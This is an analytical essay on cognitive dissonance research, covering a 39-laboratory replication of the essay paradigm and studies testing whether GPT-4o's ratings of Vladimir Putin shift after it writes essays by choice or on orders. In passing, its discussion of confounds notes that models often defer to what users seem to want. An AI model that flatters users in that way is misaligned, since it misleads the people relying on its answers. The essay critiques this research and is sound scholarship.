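The idea that people have a drive to be consistent owes much to the psychologist Leon Festinger. In his 1957 book *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, he proposed that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which people try to relieve by removing the conflict. One of his examples was a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. The smoker could quit, but as the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, smokers are more likely to find fault with the evidence or to think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

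Researchers often test cognitive dissonance theory by having people argue against their own view. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favor of them and then gives an opinion on fees. The student can't undo the essay, but can reduce the conflict between the essay and their view by becoming less opposed to higher fees.

Dissonance theory predicts that the student's opinion will change more if they wrote the essay freely. Orders or a large payment would give them an excuse for defending a view they don't hold. Without much pressure or reward, they have no such excuse, so the conflict remains until their opinion changes.

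Bem's self-perception theory predicts the same results without assuming any discomfort. It says that people judge their own attitudes much as an outside observer would. An observer who reads the student's essay will suspect that the student sees some merit in higher fees. The suspicion will be weaker if a professor ordered the student to write it, so choice matters in this theory too, because a freely written essay is better evidence of what its author thinks.

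Psychologists later came to see the theories as explaining somewhat different cases, according to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, an article on how people's avatars influence their behavior. Self-perception applies when people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance when their actions clearly contradict their beliefs.

### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

The largest test of these predictions is by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries and based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group. Psychologists often measure the size of such effects with Cohen's d:

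d = difference between the averages of two groups ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. Croyle and Cooper's effect had a d of 2.40, compared with about 0.4 for a typical effect in social psychology.

Most of the students in the replication had given their opinion on tuition fees at least a week before the laboratory session. In the session, they read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase and had already gathered enough arguments against it. They then had up to five minutes to write arguments in favor. With the high-choice group, the experimenter stressed that the task was voluntary, asked for the student's agreement and handed over a consent form. The experimenter just told the low-choice group to begin. A third group, which also had high choice, wrote about other topics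 that a future committee should examine. Two laboratories replaced the fee increase with harder exams or classes at 6 a.m.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the increase afterward (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey | Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the increase, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the increase, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
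| Wrote on a neutral topic, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Among students given high choice, those who argued for higher fees supported them about half a point more than those who wrote on a neutral topic (d = 0.26). But students who argued for higher fees ended up with almost the same opinion whether they had high or low choice (d = −0.03), even though the high-choice group felt much freer to refuse. The pattern was the same when the researchers left out students who ignored the instructions, and it did not vary significantly between laboratories.

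The students' feelings partly support Festinger's theory. Those who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those with a neutral topic, which self-perception theory doesn't predict. But the discomfort does not seem to have caused the change of opinion. Within the high-choice group, students who felt worse while writing supported the increase less afterward. Perhaps the students with the firmest opinions disliked the task most and changed their minds least.

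Vaidis and colleagues also mention self-persuasion, in which people come to believe a position because they have spent time thinking of reasons for it. The reasons only need to have some effect, and people need not feel discomfort or infer anything from their own behavior.

### Objections to the replication

Defenders of the classic result argue that the low-choice group had too much choice. Students in that group rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9 on average, close to the middle of the scale. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggest in a commentary that these students may therefore have felt dissonance too, in which case one would expect no difference between the groups. They also suspect that pandemic precautions, overly long essays and an unrelated task at the start weakened the effect.

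In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the data using how free each student felt instead of the student's group. Among students who had argued against their own view, only those who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to match the essay.

*When Replication Fails*, the replication team's response (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), identifies nine earlier experiments whose low-choice groups had felt even freer. Researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues also point out that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favor of them and also be harder to persuade. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed their opinions less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

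The effect of writing the essay still appeared, though the pandemic should have suppressed it too if it had given students something else to blame for their discomfort. And if a short unrelated task could eliminate dissonance, the theory would rarely apply in daily life, because people are nearly always doing some other task.

The older evidence is also weaker than it looks. Sleegers and colleagues collected more than 100 earlier experiments with essays and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. An experiment needs 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size, and none of the earlier ones had more than 70. Experiments this small miss most real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. If journals mainly publish positive results, many studies can report an effect that is actually much smaller or absent.

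The replication by Sleegers and colleagues makes the effect of choice an uncertain standard for judging whether a language model resembles people. They don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, which also rests on other kinds of experiments.

### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

Soon after this debate, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their team included Banaji and Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the replication's critics. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays for the Russian president Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics, each in a separate conversation. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it was free to choose a side, but that one side would be more useful to them.

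The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked it to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. The model rated his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation to keep one answer from influencing the next.

GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after writing in his favor than after writing about statistics (d = 2.16), and lower after writing against him (d = 1.80). The researchers recognized that this could be a "context window effect", in which positive text in the context makes later text more positive. They expected such an effect to be the same whether or not the model had chosen to write the essay.

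The second study tested this in 900 new conversations, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction. Half of the conversations offered the same nominal choice as before, and in the other half the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, with zero as the average of all conversations:

| Essay | Ordered | Free choice |
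|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Both essays had a larger effect when GPT-4o was given an apparent choice about writing them. Compared with the statistics essay under the same instruction, the favorable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 when GPT-4o was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it had a choice. The critical essay lowered them by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Around three-quarters of the shift seen with apparent choice therefore also occurred without it. According to the Harvard Gazette, the researchers confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

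Lehr and colleagues call these effects much larger than those in people. But the effect size d exaggerates the contrast because it depends on how much opinions vary within a group. Opinions vary much less across conversations with one model under one prompt than across a group of students, so the same change in opinion gives a larger d.

The raw scores are easier to compare than the values of d. After freely chosen essays, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher if it had praised him than if it had criticized him, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. Each gap combines a rise after praise and a fall after criticism, so each essay moved the ratings by roughly 0.75 to 1 point, or 13% to 17% of the scale's range. The students' ratings moved by half a point, about 6% of their scale's range. Relative to the scales, GPT-4o's ratings therefore moved two or three times as far as the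 students', while the values of d suggest a factor of about seven or more.

### Why choice might matter to a text predictor

Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, quotes Lehr as saying that the effect of choice "made my jaw drop" and that the team nearly left choice out of its early trials. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has the beginnings of a drive toward consistency and a functional counterpart of the human self. They reason that if it matters whether an agent chose something, there must be an agent for the model to refer to.

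But ordinary prediction could also produce an effect of choice. A language model that reads its own transcript is in the position of Bem's outside observer, trying to work out what the author of the essay thinks. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all writers admire Putin and half don't. When they may choose but know that a favorable essay would be more useful, 90% of the admirers and 60% of the others write one. When someone orders them to, they all do. Then:

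p(admirer | favorable essay, free choice) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

p(admirer | favorable essay, ordered) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%

A model that accurately predicted these writers would rate Putin higher after the freely chosen essay, even without any drive or discomfort. According to Ortega and colleagues' theory of self-delusion, a model will also make this inference from its own text, although its essay reveals no hidden opinion. The conditioning account can therefore explain the effect of choice, and researchers could have used it to predict the effect beforehand.

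The free-choice prompt also differed from the other by telling GPT-4o which kind of essay the researchers needed, and the model may have taken this as a sign of what they wanted to hear. Lehr and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking the model for its true perceptions, but models often defer to users even when nobody asks them to.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and so gave itself stronger arguments. To check this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but the check covers only differences that Claude's ratings capture. A simpler test would be to place the same essays in the assistant's turn after each version of the request, so that any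 remaining difference would have to come from the request.

Dissonance theory does not easily explain why essays for and against Putin moved GPT-4o's ratings of him by similar amounts. The theory requires a conflict between the essay and the writer's opinion, but unless GPT-4o was exactly neutral about Putin, one of the essays argued for the side it already leaned toward. An extreme essay might conflict with a moderate view on the same side, but self-perception and self-persuasion explain the symmetry more naturally because neither requires a conflict.

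### Who has to write the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) make two objections in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. One is that everything a language model writes depends on its context, so an effect of apparent choice is also an effect of text in the context, and the two explanations don't compete. They note that small changes in wording or formatting can strongly influence a model's output, and that nobody takes this as evidence of a self.

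Cummins and colleagues also object on experimental grounds. If GPT-4o's ratings shift to stay consistent with what it has written, an essay by someone else should not have the same effect. They repeated the first study three times, either having the model write the essay or supplying it in the user's message. They used the ordinary chat interface, then OpenAI's developer interface, and finally a single block of text with tags attributing each part to the user or the model. In every version, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

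In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as human, since they had described its behavior as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

The critics show that a model's ratings can shift after it reads an essay it didn't write. The same is probably true of people, who may also think better of a politician after reading a persuasive article. But finding a shift whether or not the model wrote the essay doesn't show that the two shifts are equally large. Writing the essay could add a smaller shift to the one caused by its content, and separating these effects requires comparing the sizes of the shifts in the two conditions.

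Cummins and colleagues also go too far when they deny that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. In Wang and Koch's experiment, GPT-4o adopted a position far more often when the prompt presented that position as the model's own previous answer, and Li and colleagues found that some other models mark their own messages internally. Both findings depend on labels in the context, which supports the point that everything works through the context, but they contradict the claim that authorship makes no difference.

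The three repetitions also didn't compare essays the model chose to write with essays it was told to write, which is the comparison that matters most to Lehr and colleagues. The critics' evidence therefore weakens the case for dissonance in the first study but doesn't directly test the second. Lehr and colleagues show that the wording of the request affects the ratings, but not that a self or a drive causes this effect.

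A single experiment could address both questions by keeping the essay fixed and varying whether it is attributed to the model or to someone else, and whether its author had a choice about writing it. If choice mattered only for essays attributed to the model, the effect would be specific to the model's own statements. If a stranger's freely written essay also influenced the model more than one written on orders, the model would probably just be treating sincere opinions as better evidence.

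### A result from the textbooks

GPT-4o showed an effect of choice that students in the largest experiment, run in 39 laboratories, did not. Its behavior was therefore closer to psychology textbooks' descriptions of people than to the students' behavior. Most of these textbooks discuss cognitive dissonance, and GPT-4o's training text very likely included many accounts of the essay experiment.

The model may therefore have recognized the experiment and continued it in the familiar way. Lehr and colleagues describe their free-choice instruction as typical of research on people, which makes the experiment easier to recognize. Replacing Putin with Xi or El-Sisi but keeping the same procedure does little to rule this out.

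In their study of people, Vaidis and colleagues encouraged laboratories to recruit first-year students, who were less likely to know the theory, and excluded 411 participants who guessed the study's purpose when asked afterward. Experimenters can't screen out this knowledge in a model trained on the textbooks, but they can disguise the procedure. For instance, GPT-4o might write a product description, either at its own suggestion or on a manager's orders, and later advise a customer on whether to buy the product. It would also help to name the original experiment in some of the prompts. If the effect of choice appeared only in those prompts, the model would be reproducing a known result rather than reacting to the situation.

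However, a model may not reproduce a famous result even if it recognizes the experiment from its training data. Barkett and colleagues did not find Staw's result when they adapted his investment experiment for o4-mini, and the models in Pate and colleagues' political studies did not closely follow the human pattern either. But these were different models and experiments, and o4-mini reasons before it answers, so it may have recognized what was being tested and avoided the effect.

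Text could also transmit the effect less directly. People commonly assume that others mean what they say freely and may not mean what they say under orders. Novels, court reports and ordinary arguments reflect this assumption, whether or not choosing to write an essay changes the writer's mind. A model trained on such text could learn how people *expect* choice to affect opinions. Lehr and colleagues conclude that language must carry human tendencies toward consistency, but it may instead carry human beliefs about those tendencies.

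### Whether conditioning excludes a motive

Cummins and colleagues' point about levels of explanation also limits their own argument. If every effect in a language model works through its context, showing that a particular effect does so cannot rule out a motive, just as explaining which neurons fire when someone reaches for a sandwich doesn't show that the person isn't hungry.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object more generally to the claim that models are "just" next-token predictors. They call this dismissal "Justaism" and argue that it neither specifies the essential capacity models supposedly lack nor shows that they lack it. Predicting the next token describes a model's task, but not what the model has to represent or compute to perform it well. For example, a model that predicts chess moves may or may not keep track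 of the board, and researchers have to examine the model to find out.

By this argument, critics need to name something that a motive requires and models lack, but the argument doesn't show that models have motives. People who attribute a drive to a model need to be equally specific, because otherwise any tendency to repeat earlier statements could count as a drive for consistency.

"Only conditioning" can express two claims. The first is that a model's output depends on its context and parameters, which is true of everything the model writes and compatible with any motive. The second is that the model has learned only a general ability to continue text, and no process that specifically protects its own commitments. Only the second claim competes with the motive account, and experiments can provide evidence against it.

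Dissonance research suggests that a motive might require, among other things, a state that more than one action can relieve. A hungry person may look for bread, soup or fruit, and eating any one of them makes the others less attractive, so hunger is more than a tendency to eat bread when it is present. Festinger's smoker can likewise quit, doubt the evidence that smoking is harmful, or think of a healthy grandmother who smoked, and each of these makes the others less necessary.

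Researchers have looked for substitutes for attitude change in people. Vaidis and colleagues cite experiments in which affirming their values reduced people's attitude change, and others in which people treated the issue as trivial or denied responsibility for their actions. Blaming the discomfort on something else can also prevent attitude change. Many of these experiments had the small samples that Sleegers and colleagues criticize, so the evidence for substitution in people needs replication too.

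By this standard, the Putin experiment is incomplete. It shows only one response, a changed rating, and gives the model no other way to resolve a conflict. If the model has a drive for consistency, a chance to dismiss the essay as a writing exercise, for instance, should bring its ratings back toward normal more than a control passage without that excuse. The researchers told every group to set the essay aside, so the results don't show whether this instruction reduced the shift.

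The requirement can also make a theory too flexible. Sleegers and colleagues warn that if people can reduce dissonance in many ways, a defender of the theory can explain away any failure by supposing that participants reduced it in some other way. The test is fair only if researchers say in advance which alternative they will offer and what effect it should have.

If a model passed such a test, a supporter of the conditioning account could reply that it had merely learned how people with a drive for consistency behave, including the excuses they accept. But to imitate this behavior in unfamiliar situations, the model would need something that conflict triggers, that can lead to several different responses, and that fades when one of them succeeds. If a motive is whatever plays this role, the model would have one, and conditioning would describe how it worked. If a motive also requires felt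 discomfort, no pattern of ratings could show whether the model had one.

Shanahan and colleagues would probably attribute any wish to be consistent to the character that the model was playing. That wish would cover only what the current context presented as the character's own, including essays that someone else had written, whereas a person's also covers things they said years ago.
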